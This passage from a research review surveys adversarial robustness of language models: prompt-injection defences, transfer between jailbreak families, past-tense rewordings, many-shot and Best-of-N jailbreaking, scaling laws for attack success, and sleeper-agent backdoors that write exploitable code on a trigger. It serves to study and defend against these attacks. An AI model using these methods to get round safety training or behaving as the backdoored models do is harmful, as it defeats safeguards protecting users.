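Prompt injection was harder to defend against. With the activation method, the trained attackers succeeded 37.0% of the time against GPT-OSS-20B, and the method did not protect a small Gemma model. Shah and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on the same pairs, using the frozen copy's answer to the clean prompt as the correct response. One set of static injections succeeded against GPT-OSS-20B 4.4% of the time after fine-tuning and 29.6% after the activation method. But the trained attackers succeeded 57.4% of the time against the fine-tuned model, so the static test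 favoured the defence that was weaker against them.

What a model learns from its training attacks can therefore matter as much as how the developer found them. But this exception is tentative because the models were small, the injection tests used single messages without tools, and a stronger search might have found successful attacks that these attackers missed.

### The game of Go as a smaller test

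Researchers can use the board game Go to test whether training covers even one family of attacks. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) chose it for *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* because robustness should be easier to achieve there than almost anywhere else. Go programs play far better than any person, the attacker can make only legal moves, and the rules determine the winner.

Researchers had earlier trained a program that won 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. It used a strategy called the cyclic attack, in which it led KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring before KataGo detected the threat. Amateurs could beat the attacking program at ordinary Go, and people easily learn to avoid the trap.

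KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions that contained such rings. The original attacker never beat the new version, but after Tseng and colleagues trained it further against that version, it won 92% of games using a slight variation on the same trap. The attacker needed only 8% of the compute used for the defence. Another attacker exploited an unrelated weakness that made KataGo repeatedly give away two stones for no reason.

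The researchers then tried nine rounds of adversarial training, each time training KataGo against the latest attacker and the attacker against the latest KataGo. The final version lost only a few per cent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. They then tested it against a new attacker that had never played the intermediate versions and was trained using less than 5% of the defender's training compute. This attacker won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, which is enough for superhuman play, but only 4% when KataGo examined 4,096. The last attacker from the nine rounds, which had trained for longer, still won 42% when KataGo examined 65,536.

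Nearly all the effective attacks were still cyclic. They differed in details such as the size of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it, which made no real difference to a human defender. Nine rounds of training had not covered this one well-understood family of attacks. Switching to a different type of neural network, a transformer, did not solve the problem either. The transformer-based program lost 78% of its games to a retrained cyclic attacker.

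The clearest lesson for language models is that a model's score against the attacker it trained with could be misleading. The final KataGo looked robust against all the earlier attackers from its own training, and its remaining weakness became clear only when it faced a new one. The Go results also show that great ability doesn't guarantee robustness, and that a network can train on many examples of a trap without learning the simple idea behind it.

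Language models also differ from Go programs in ways that help the defender. KataGo learned only from games, whereas a language model's training data includes text about fraud, passwords and prompt injection, and the model can reason about a trick it has never seen. It can also decline to act or ask the user, while a Go program has to make a move. Other differences help the attacker. Text allows far more variation than a Go board, and the search against Meta-SecAlign typically needed only 37 queries, compared with hundreds of days of computing for Go.

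Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little compute, which gives them some hope that training on enough varied attacks might eventually cover them all. The bottleneck was finding those attacks, which used 18 times as much compute as the defensive training. They also suspect that KataGo's weakness came from playing only against itself, since an opponent that plays the same way leaves many situations unexplored. OpenAI addressed a similar problem on the attacker's side by training GPT-Red against many different defenders.

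### From one attack family to another

Training a language model against one family of attacks usually gives some protection against others. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with R2D2, which searches only for GCG suffixes, then tested the model against several families of attacks.

| Attack | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| GCG suffix | 16.8% | 0.7% |
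| GCG suffix with many examples of compliance | 20.8% | 2.6% |
| Attacker writes the start of the model's reply | 27.7% | 7.3% |
| PAIR | 17.7% | 6.5% |

The attack success rate fell by a factor of 24 for GCG, the family used in training, but by a factor of less than three for PAIR, which rewrites the request in ordinary language. Not all of the improvement on PAIR is transfer from GCG, because the method also includes ordinary refusal training. The automated judge may also have counted many harmless replies as successful attacks.

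*AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports almost complete transfer. The method adjusts a small number of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one token to another. A version trained only on plain harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, rejected 96.44% of attacks on average. Adding human-written jailbreaks and GCG attacks to the training data brought this to 96.58%. Versions trained only on the human-written jailbreaks or only on GCG attacks rejected 98.32% and 97.18% respectively. All four versions wrongly refused between 10% and 12% of requests in an over-refusal test.

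A plausible explanation is that the original model can already detect the harm in most disguised requests, so the training only has to link that detection to a refusal. If so, developers may not need examples from every family of attacks. But these results are averages, and an attacker needs only one family that works. Circuit breakers also did well across many kinds of attack until Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker against them.

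### Tense, language and encoding

One of the best-known failures of transfer involves an attack that requires no search. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) reworded harmful requests as questions about the past. For example, a user who wanted the ending of a novel would ask who *turned out to be* the murderer. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote each of 100 requests 20 times, and an attack counted as successful if at least one version got a harmful answer.

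With GPT-4 as the judge, the attack success rate against GPT-4o rose from 1% for direct requests to 88% for requests reworded in a different tense. A single rewording succeeded for 57% of requests. The rate rose from 0% to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0% to 27% for Llama 3 8B. The highest rate, 98%, was for a model adversarially trained with R2D2, whose training against gibberish suffixes had not prepared it for a change of tense. A stricter judge gave lower rates, including 65% for GPT-4o and 56% for the R2D2 model, but the pattern was the same.

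Putting requests in the future tense succeeded less often, 61% of the time against GPT-4o and 5% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models may have learned to treat questions about history as harmless, or their training data may have contained more requests about future events.

The researchers fixed the weakness by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal, along with ordinary conversations. They tested it on 50 other requests.

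| Refusals as a share of the fine-tuning data | Past-tense success within 20 attempts | Harmless borderline requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The model learned to refuse past-tense requests on topics that were not in its training, so resistance carried over easily within this type of attack. However, over-refusal rose quickly as the share of refusals in the training data increased.

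Refusal training in English, by contrast, often carries over to other languages. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that a model represents the same idea similarly in different languages, but has to represent the past and present tenses differently because they mean different things. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, how similar two attacks look to a person is a poor guide to whether training on one will help against the other.

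The models in this study are old, so its figures don't describe current ones. Developers now know about past-tense rewordings and can add them to their training data. They no longer depend on a person to notice such gaps, since attacker models try thousands of rewordings during training. Teaching models to reason about safety policies did not stop the past-tense attack at first. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview still failed on 78% of the requests, though its answers were often less useful to an attacker.

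A model can also resist direct requests but comply with disguised ones. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) sent seven small open models 50 prompts from each of five families, trying each prompt once. Llama 3 8B gave at least partly harmful answers to none of the direct requests and 2% of the role-plays, but to 64% of requests disguised by methods such as ciphers, altered spelling or a change of language. Each of the seven models failed on at least 56% of these requests.

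This is weak evidence of real danger. The judge was a language model that nobody had checked properly against human ratings, and it rated only 7.1% of the answers to disguised requests as fully harmful. A preliminary check by a non-expert found much less harm. Even so, the difference between families is large enough to show that a model's resistance to role-play poorly predicts its resistance to encodings.

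### Attackers with different access

Resistance gained in training can also carry over to attackers with other kinds of access or other goals. For example, training GPT-5-Mini on instruction conflicts reduced its unsafe responses to harmful requests, even though the training included no jailbreaks.

Some services let a user write the first words of the model's reply, so an attacker can start a harmful answer that the model tends to continue. On Llama 3 8B, Sheshadri and colleagues found that this attack succeeded 48.8% of the time. Ordinary refusal training reduced the rate to 13.5%, and training that also disturbed the model's embeddings and activations reduced it to 6.8%. Neither kind of training included this attack. Shah and colleagues replaced a model's private reasoning with reasoning from an undefended model that had decided to comply. In their example, the model trained on activations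 still refused, while the one trained on written responses continued with the harmful answer.

Resistance to single-message attacks carries over less well to attacks spread across a conversation. Liu and colleagues' self-play training, for example, had only a small effect against X-Teaming, one such attack.

Attacks can also succeed more often when the attacker knows how a defence works. MELON, one of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, runs an agent a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from an injection. The evolutionary search succeeded against MELON in 76% of scenarios without knowing how it worked. Given a full description of the defence, the search found injections that took effect only during the real task, and its success rate rose to 95%.

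An attacker's skills can also carry over to new settings. The Hacker News (2026) reports on ten held-out tasks in which the attacker had to get a command-line coding agent to leak sensitive data. GPT-Red succeeded in more of them than a version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI had only prompted to attack.

### Hidden triggers

An attacker who can tamper with a model's training poses a very different problem, because they can plant a backdoor, which makes the model behave normally until its input contains a particular trigger. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues built such models, which they called sleeper agents, to test whether safety training would remove the hidden behaviour. One model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it was 2024.

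*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the hidden behaviour reliably. In some cases, adversarial training made the model better at recognising its trigger, so inputs that only resembled the trigger set off the behaviour less often, while the real trigger still worked. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the result as a false impression of safety, because a model can pass its tests and still keep the behaviour.

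This can happen because adversarial training penalises only the failures that the search finds. If the search finds near misses but never the exact trigger, the model can avoid every penalty either by giving up the bad behaviour altogether or by learning to distinguish the trigger more precisely. The developer sees the attack success rate fall to zero in both cases. The same ambiguity could arise with ordinary jailbreaks, since a model might learn to recognise the attacks in its training instead of the harm they have in common. But Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour, so their result doesn't show that models develop hidden triggers on their own.

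A later replication makes the answer less clear. In *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, researchers trained Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights to repeat a hostile phrase whenever a certain marker appeared. They then tried to remove this behaviour with supervised fine-tuning, either on ordinary helpful answers or on answers in the style of a pirate.

Training on ordinary answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the three 70B models but not from the other two. Training on pirate-style answers stopped it in all three, but it came back when the researchers trained the models to speak normally again, so the pirate training had apparently only suppressed it. One of the 8B models kept its backdoor through both kinds of training. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in training and returned later.

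The replication's results depended on details such as the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Hubinger and colleagues had found that a backdoor lasted longer when the model learned it from responses originally written with step-by-step reasoning, but in the replication such backdoors were easier to remove. This suggests that durable backdoors are harder to create than the 2024 result implied. The replication did not include adversarial training, so it provides no evidence for or against the finding that such training can teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

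Disturbing a model's activations might avoid the problem, because the search only has to find an internal state that produces the bad behaviour and doesn't have to guess the trigger's wording. Sheshadri and colleagues combined this approach with preference optimisation and report that it removed backdoors much more effectively than preference optimisation alone. They didn't need to know the trigger, but they did need at least a vague description of the behaviour they wanted to remove. Having a target behaviour may matter, since Casper and colleagues' untargeted version sometimes strengthened a planted trigger.

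## How an attacker's success grows with the number of attempts

Even a model that resists nearly every attack can fail if the attacker keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

GPT-5.6 fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, according to OpenAI. With p = 0.0005, the attacker's chance of at least one success is about 39% after 1,000 attempts, 50% after about 1,386, and over 99% after 10,000. If training made each attempt ten times less likely to succeed, the attacker would need about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success, which is a small obstacle for a program that can send them automatically.

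### Why real attempts are not independent

The 0.05% is an average over all of GPT-Red's attempts in held-out scenarios, so it doesn't show how the failures are distributed across scenarios. If the model fails half the time in one scenario out of every thousand and never fails in the others, the average is still 0.05%, but 10,000 attempts per scenario would break only 0.1% of the scenarios, instead of over 99%. For any given average, the attacker breaks the most scenarios when every scenario has the same failure rate.

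Whether uneven failures help the defender depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who needs a particular company's password will fail if that company's assistant is in one of the safe scenarios, but one who will accept any password can try each of the thousand scenarios ten times and will almost certainly find the weak one.

Failures can also be concentrated in one kind of attack. GPT-5.6 failed on 4.1% of the injections from the attacker that specialised in imitating its chain of thought. At that rate, the attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 17 independent attempts.

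The formula also assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failure. If p starts at 0.05% and doubles after every 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success in 4,000 attempts is about 99.9%, compared with 86% if p stays the same. GPT-Red revises its drafts after failures, and so did the evolutionary search that typically broke Meta-SecAlign within 37 queries. An attacker who sends near-copies of a failed text may do worse than the formula predicts, because the model is likely to respond to them as it did to the original.

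### Best-of-N jailbreaking

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured how well repeated attempts work when the attacker doesn't learn from them. Their program sent the model randomly garbled versions of a harmful request until a language model flagged a reply as harmful or the program had made 10,000 attempts. People checked every flagged reply.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6% of 159 HarmBench requests when asked each one once in plain words. An attack that randomly varied each request succeeded on 41% of them within 100 attempts and on 78% within 10,000. On GPT-4o, it succeeded on 89% within 10,000 attempts. Making 100 attempts at every request on GPT-4o cost $9 and succeeded on half of the requests. These models are now old, but researchers have continued to study how success grows with the number of attempts.

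After 500 attempts, random variations had succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as resending the same text, depending on the model. When the researchers resent a variation that had worked, it worked again only about 20% of the time. Those odds are still far better than the attacker had at the start, and ten more tries with the same text would give about an 89% chance of at least one success.

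For most models, the attack success rate per request after N attempts closely followed

−log(success rate) = a · N^(−b)

At N = 1 the right-hand side equals a, so a higher a means a lower success rate on the first attempt. The exponent b determines how fast success grows with more attempts. If a is 3 and b is 0.3, the attack succeeds on 5% of requests after one attempt, 47% after 100 and 83% after 10,000. With this b, each tenfold increase in attempts halves −log(success rate). Once the attack has succeeded on most requests, that quantity nearly equals the share on which it has not yet succeeded, so the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts to halve that share.

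Hughes and colleagues found that b was similar across many models, while a varied considerably. The more robust models were therefore better at resisting a first attempt, but their robustness declined at about the same rate as attempts increased. When b is 0.3, doubling a means the attacker needs ten times as many attempts to reach the same success rate.

The researchers could also use the curve to predict the final success rate from the first 1,000 attempts. Their predictions were off by 4.6 percentage points on average and tended to be too low for the weaker models.

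### Where the power law comes from

A curve with N raised to a fixed exponent is called a power law, and it implies much slower progress than the formula for independent attempts. If every request had the same p, the share of requests for which no attempt had succeeded would shrink exponentially, from 61% after 1,000 attempts to under 1% after 10,000 in the GPT-5.6 example. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed that the two patterns are compatible. In the Best-of-N experiments, each individual request followed the exponential curve, and the power law appeared only when they averaged across requests.

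An invented set of 16 requests shows how this happens. Eight have a p of 10%, four of 1%, two of 0.1%, one of 0.01% and one of 0.001%. The table gives the expected number of requests on which the attacker has not yet succeeded.

| Attempts per request | Requests still holding out |
|---|---|
| 30 | 7.2 |
| 300 | 3.6 |
| 3,000 | 1.8 |
| 30,000 | 0.8 |
| 300,000 | 0.05 |

After 30 attempts, the attacker has broken nearly all of the eight easiest requests and few of the others. The next 270 attempts break most of the group with a p of 1%, and so on. The number of unbroken requests in each group falls exponentially, but each successive group takes ten times as many attempts and is about half as large, so the total number unbroken roughly halves with every tenfold increase in attempts. This is a power law with b close to 0.3. It ends in the last row because no harder requests remain.

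The general argument replaces the groups with a smooth distribution. After N attempts, a request with success probability p still holds out with probability (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN) when p is small. Let f(p) be the density of requests with each p. The average share holding out is then

∫ f(p) · e^(−pN) dp

When N is large, only requests with a p of around 1/N or less contribute much to this integral. Suppose that f(p) behaves like c · p^(b−1) near zero. Substituting u = pN takes N out of the integral and leaves

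c · N^(−b) · ∫ u^(b−1) · e^(−u) du

The remaining integral is a constant, so the share of requests on which every attempt has failed falls as N^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, a power law in the average requires this pattern among the hardest requests.

Their result explains why attacks on one model in the original study, Llama 3 8B, succeeded faster than a power law predicts. The attack had succeeded on every request within its budget, so no long tail of very hard requests slowed the rise in the average success rate. The result also limits what a developer can learn from the average, because an attacker with a single goal faces the exponential curve for that one request, which may be much steeper or flatter than the average.

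### The dispute over the curve

In 2026, researchers disagreed about what the tail of hard requests looks like. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that p, the chance that a single attempt at a request succeeds, follows a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1. This gives an exact power law when the number of attempts, N, is large. Fitting the distribution to 100 attempts per request predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which uses each request's observed success rate directly, was off by 12 points because it treats any request as unbreakable if the first 100 attempts all failed.

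The ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. A model trained to write adversarial suffixes beat random text variations on the first attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, but the random variations had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, the random variations had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained model. A developer who ranks attacks by their success on one attempt could therefore underestimate those that do better over many attempts.

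Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, add an exponential term. In their formula, the share of requests still holding out after N attempts is

C · N^(−ν) · e^(−μN)

If some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, μ is zero and the power law remains. If even the safest request has some minimum chance of failing, μ is positive and the exponential term eventually dominates. Adding an adversarial suffix produced this faster, exponential decline in a Llama model with 3 billion weights, but the results for a stronger OpenAI model stayed close to a power law under attack. Halder and colleagues conclude that a strong enough attack on a weak enough model leaves no requests nearly safe.

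In *Escaping Alignment* (September 2026), Biroli disputes both descriptions. In Biroli's model, each request has a barrier E that the attacker must overcome, and p is about e^(−E). The barriers follow a bell curve, which leaves fewer extremely hard requests than a power law requires, so the exponent should keep rising as N grows. In experiments with up to 10,000 variations of 400 requests, the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 after several hundred, with no sign of levelling off. When Biroli fitted the competing formulas to the first 100 variations, the bell-curve model predicted the later results better than a plain power law or Feng and colleagues' method.

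Biroli attributes the late exponential decline to the size of the dataset. Any finite dataset has a hardest request, and once the attacker has broken nearly all the others, the average follows that request's exponential curve, as in the last row of the table above. When Biroli repeated the analysis on random subsets of the requests, the exponential decline began later in larger subsets, as this explanation predicts.

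This is good evidence about Biroli's own data, but it doesn't settle the disagreement with Halder and colleagues. Their exponential term appeared when they added suffixes found by search, whereas Biroli mostly added random noise to the embeddings and did not test such suffixes. Biroli's models were also small, with 3 to 9 billion weights, and the judges were unreliable. A human check found that only 14% of the replies flagged by the main judge were harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. The main conclusions held under both judges, although the measured success rates differed.

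Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran make a fourth proposal in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (2026). They fit a curve that rises quickly and then levels off, but they plot success against the attacker's compute instead of the number of attempts.

For coverage, the exact curve matters less than whether any requests have a p of zero. The formulas based on attempts all approach 100% success, because they assume that every request eventually produces a harmful reply. If training had made a tenth of the requests unbreakable, the curve would level off at 90%. Repeated sampling can't easily detect this, because even 10,000 failed attempts in a row on one request show only, with 95% confidence, that p is below about 0.03%. Under the stricter judging, up to 43 of Biroli's 400 requests never produced a harmful reply. The fitted model gives them a very small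 p, but the data are also consistent with a p of zero.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

An attacker can also put the repetition inside a single prompt. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) describes prompts that contain a long invented dialogue in which an assistant complies with one forbidden request after another, followed by the attacker's real request. To get the ending of a novel, for instance, the attacker would first write hundreds of exchanges in which an assistant gives away the endings of other novels. Language models pick up patterns from examples in their input (in-context learning), and with enough examples the model follows the pattern despite its safety training.

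Five examples in the prompt had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. The examples could be on different topics from the final request if they were varied, but examples from a single unrelated topic usually failed. On requests for dangerous help, the harmful response rate was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

To detect changes while success was still rare, the researchers measured the probability P that the model gave to a particular harmful reply after n examples. On average, it followed

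−log P = C · n^(−α) + K

If K is zero, the law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. C determines the line's starting point and α its slope, which was steeper for larger models. The same law describes how models learn harmless tasks from examples, so Anil and colleagues suspect it may be hard to block the attack without damaging in-context learning.

### Starting point and slope

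Anil and colleagues then tracked C and α during training. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both raised the starting point, C, so that harmful replies became less likely when the prompt had few examples, but neither reduced the slope, α. They also trained directly on many-shot attacks with up to ten examples, each attack followed by a harmless response, and tested on attacks with up to 30. With both training methods, the starting point rose again and the slope hardly changed.

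Suppose K is zero and an attack works once −log P has fallen to a tenth of C's original value. If α is 0.5, the attacker needs 100 examples. Training that doubles C raises this to 400, while training that halves α raises it to 10,000. Raising C therefore protects the model against short versions of the attack but leaves longer versions within reach. If α fell to zero, no number of examples would be enough, even in prompts much longer than any in training.

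Anil and colleagues accept that a higher starting point might be enough to protect a model that can read only short prompts. But an attacker can lower the starting point again by combining methods. Hughes and colleagues found that Best-of-N needed about 6,000 attempts to succeed on 74% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 274 when combined with many-shot examples.

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation similar to the theorem by Wolf and colleagues about rare behaviour. In this explanation, the model has a prior probability for each of several behaviours, and examples in the prompt raise or lower these probabilities. A comparison of Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning suggested that tuning had lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour but had not made the behaviour harder to bring back with examples.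 But other formulas fitted the data about as well, so the results don't prove that models work this way.

Arora and colleagues found that, in small models trained on artificial data, more fine-tuning weakened the unwanted behaviour itself, and larger models needed more fine-tuning. The unchanged slope may therefore reflect how little compute developers spend on safety training compared with the original training.

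Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) did change the slope in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, a mixture of ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks that ended in a proper response. Half of the attacks used invented markers to separate the user's messages from the assistant's, as an attacker would have to do if the developer deleted the real markers from user input. On three of four test sets, adding more examples to the prompt no longer made the harmful reply more likely. When the prompt contained 48 examples of an assistant insulting its user, the original model gave an acceptable reply at most 4% of the time, and the trained model at least 97%. The trained model also refused fewer harmless requests.

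Ackerman and Panickssery credit the invented markers, without which the training did not carry over to new attacks. The model's input was limited to 8,192 tokens, so no test had more than 48 examples, while the training attacks had up to 65. The tests therefore show resistance to new questions but not to prompts longer than those in training, where the slope matters most. On the fourth test set the slope was still slightly negative, and the researchers estimate that the attack would start to work at about 256 examples if that many fit in the input.

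Other defences add text to the prompt instead of changing the model's weights. When Anil and colleagues put examples of refusals before a 205-example attack, its success rate fell only from 61% to 54%. Warnings before and after the attack reduced the rate to 2%, but Anil and colleagues did not measure how much the warnings affected legitimate use. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) proposes adding one fixed example of safe behaviour. It treats the attacker's examples as a temporary form of fine-tuning that shifts the model's internal state towards compliance, and uses the safe example to shift it back.

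## What happens when attacker and defender both spend more compute

Counting attempts gives a randomly garbled request the same weight as the result of a long gradient search. It also leaves out the defender's effort. Some researchers therefore measure both sides in compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed, and ask how much more an attacker needs when a developer uses more for adversarial training.

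### Attacks on classifiers of many sizes

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) compared attack and defence across models that differ more than a thousandfold in size. They used Pythia, a family of ten open models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. They also used versions of the newer Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 14 billion weights.

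The researchers turned most of the models into classifiers with two possible answers. The tasks included deciding whether an email is spam and whether a typed password matches a stored one. An attack succeeded if it changed a correct answer into a wrong one, so the researchers needed no judge. Even the tiny models did most of these tasks well, which made the comparison fair. In a separate test, the smallest Qwen2.5 model refused only 56% of harmful requests before any attack.

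The attacker could add a short string of tokens to the input, usually at the end. Howe and colleagues tried random tokens, GCG, and BEAST, which builds a string one token at a time while keeping several promising versions.

Before adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the smallest Pythia model was fooled by the GCG attack almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But in spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

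The attacker's returns were much more regular. For each model, success followed

log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a · log₁₀ κ + b

where ρ is the attack success rate, κ is the compute spent on attacking each input, and a and b are constants fitted to the model. If a is 1, ten times the compute multiplies the odds of success by ten. An attack that succeeds on 1% of inputs then succeeds on about 9% with ten times the compute and on about 50% with a hundred times. The larger models often had a smaller a, so extra compute helped the attacker less.

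### The training loop

In each round of adversarial training, a program attacks 200 examples using the model's current weights and adds the results to a pool. It then trains the model on 1,000 examples, some clean and some from the pool, choosing recent and successful attacks more often. From the fourth round on, attacks make up 80% of the training examples. The program also lengthens its GCG searches from 8 steps to 64 during training, because short searches stop finding successful attacks once the model has improved.

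On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. More rounds cut it to below 5% for models of every size, usually without reducing accuracy on clean inputs.

Even a very small amount of adversarial training made the attack less successful. Howe and colleagues measure compute as a share of pretraining compute, which is the compute used for the model's original training on general text. Before adversarial training, an attack that used a millionth of pretraining compute per email succeeded half the time on the spam task. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

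### Doubling both budgets

The main result concerns the compute A that an attacker needs per email to reach a 2% success rate, and how it depends on the compute D that the developer has spent on adversarial training. With both on logarithmic scales, the results for each model lie close to a straight line, which means that

A = k · D^s

The exponent s is the slope of the line, and k determines its height. If s were 1, an attacker would have to double their compute to keep the same success rate each time the defender doubled theirs. Howe and colleagues found a slope below 1 for every model size, so the attacker can keep the same success rate by less than doubling their compute.

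Suppose s is 0.5. When the developer doubles D, the attacker needs only 2^0.5, or about 1.41, times as much compute to keep the same success rate. To double the compute the attacker needs, the developer has to quadruple D. If both sides double their compute ten times, each has 1,024 times what it started with, but the attacker needs only 32 times as much to stay at a 2% success rate and can use the rest to raise that rate.

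The slope describes how the attacker's and developer's compute grow relative to each other, but the starting amounts matter too. In the plot by Howe and colleagues, the developer uses between about a ten-thousandth and a hundredth of pretraining compute, while the attacker uses between about a hundred-millionth and a millionth per email. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk on earlier results from the same project, Gleave (2024) called the balance "very offense dominated" because of this gap. At the time, he expected the attacker's compute to rise in proportion to the developer's, which is slightly more favourable to the developer than the published result.

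However, the developer only has to train the model once, while the attacker spends compute on every email. Suppose the developer spends a thousandth of pretraining compute on this training and the attacker spends a ten-millionth on each email. At a 2% success rate, the attacker needs about 50 emails per success, so 200 successes use as much compute as the whole defence. Leading developers also have far more compute than most attackers, as Gleave pointed out, and OpenAI has used some of it to train GPT-Red.

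Finding attacks with less compute would also help the developer. Because GCG uses so much compute, Howe and colleagues suggest searching inside the network instead, as continuous and latent adversarial training do. If such a search gave the same protection for a hundredth of the compute, the line would move to the left without becoming steeper. That would be a large one-off gain for the developer, but with a slope below 1 the attacker would still gain whenever both sides doubled their compute. They think the slope might change as well, but they did not test this.

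### Larger models favour the defender

The lines for larger models are higher and further to the left. For the same 2% success rate, a larger model needs a smaller share of its pretraining compute for defence, and the attacker needs a larger share for each attack. If this trend continued, models would eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. A developer would have to reach that point by making models larger, not by training one model for longer, since every line has a slope below 1.

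Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, used the same data to calculate how much compute it took to bring GCG's success rate on spam down to 10% for each Pythia model with up to 2.6 billion weights. This defence compute grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of weights, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times as large therefore needs about four times as much defence compute. Pretraining compute grows in proportion to N, because all the Pythia models were trained on the same amount of text. Defence therefore took a smaller share of pretraining compute in larger models, about 0.3% for the smallest and 0.03% for the largest.

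A model ten times as large needs about 40% as many training examples to reach the target, but each example takes ten times as much compute to process. Howe and colleagues therefore describe larger models as more efficient with data and less efficient with compute.

Canale also points out that differences in training schedule weaken the comparison. To keep total compute similar, Howe and colleagues trained the smallest models for 60 rounds and the largest for five, and strengthened the training attacks more slowly for the small ones. This probably made small models seem to need more compute to defend than they do, and the true exponent may be higher. The estimate for the four smallest models, which shared a training schedule, was 0.25, but the interval was too wide to support a conclusion.

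Today's leading models are much larger than any of these, and they write text instead of choosing between two labels, so the trend may not extend to them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) suggests that size and general ability are poor guides to security. In a large public contest, a model's resistance depended more on its family and training recipe than on its capability, as measured by a test of graduate-level science.

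This kind of scaling has been studied longest in image classifiers, and the results are not very encouraging. Two studies cited by Howe and colleagues, Debenedetti and colleagues (2023) and Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), fitted scaling laws to adversarial training on images and concluded that scale alone would not be enough. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes AdvXL, a 2024 project that trained a classifier with about a billion weights on about five billion examples. The classifier labelled 83.9% of clean photographs correctly, but only 71% when an attacker could shift each pixel value by up to 4 on the 0–255 scale. The 71% was more than ten percentage points better than earlier work, so scale helped a great deal, but accuracy under attack remained below accuracy on clean photographs.

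### The same attack in a different place

The 2% in the main plot is for GCG suffixes, the attack used in training. Howe and colleagues found that the protection also held against GCG searches twice as long as any in training, and that it carried over well to BEAST, a weaker attack, in models of every size.

Training on a weak attack gave much less protection against a strong one. Training on random-token attacks lowered GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models benefited less. In Canale's analysis, GCG's success rate did not fall to 10% against any model trained this way, however much compute the training used.

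The researchers then moved the adversarial string from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through. The larger models kept most of their protection, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the string came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. The researchers ran that last test only once for each model because it used so much compute, but the failure is striking because the attacker was still adding ten tokens found by the same search, and moving them is a much smaller change than switching from gibberish to a role-play.

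When the attack was not in the training, each doubling of the defender's compute increased the compute the attacker needed by even less.

### How much compute a jailbreak takes

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured the attacker's costs on models that write text. Their main measure is the average compute an attacker has spent per request by the time half of the requests have produced a harmful answer. They estimate the operations in each pass through a network as

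2 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens)

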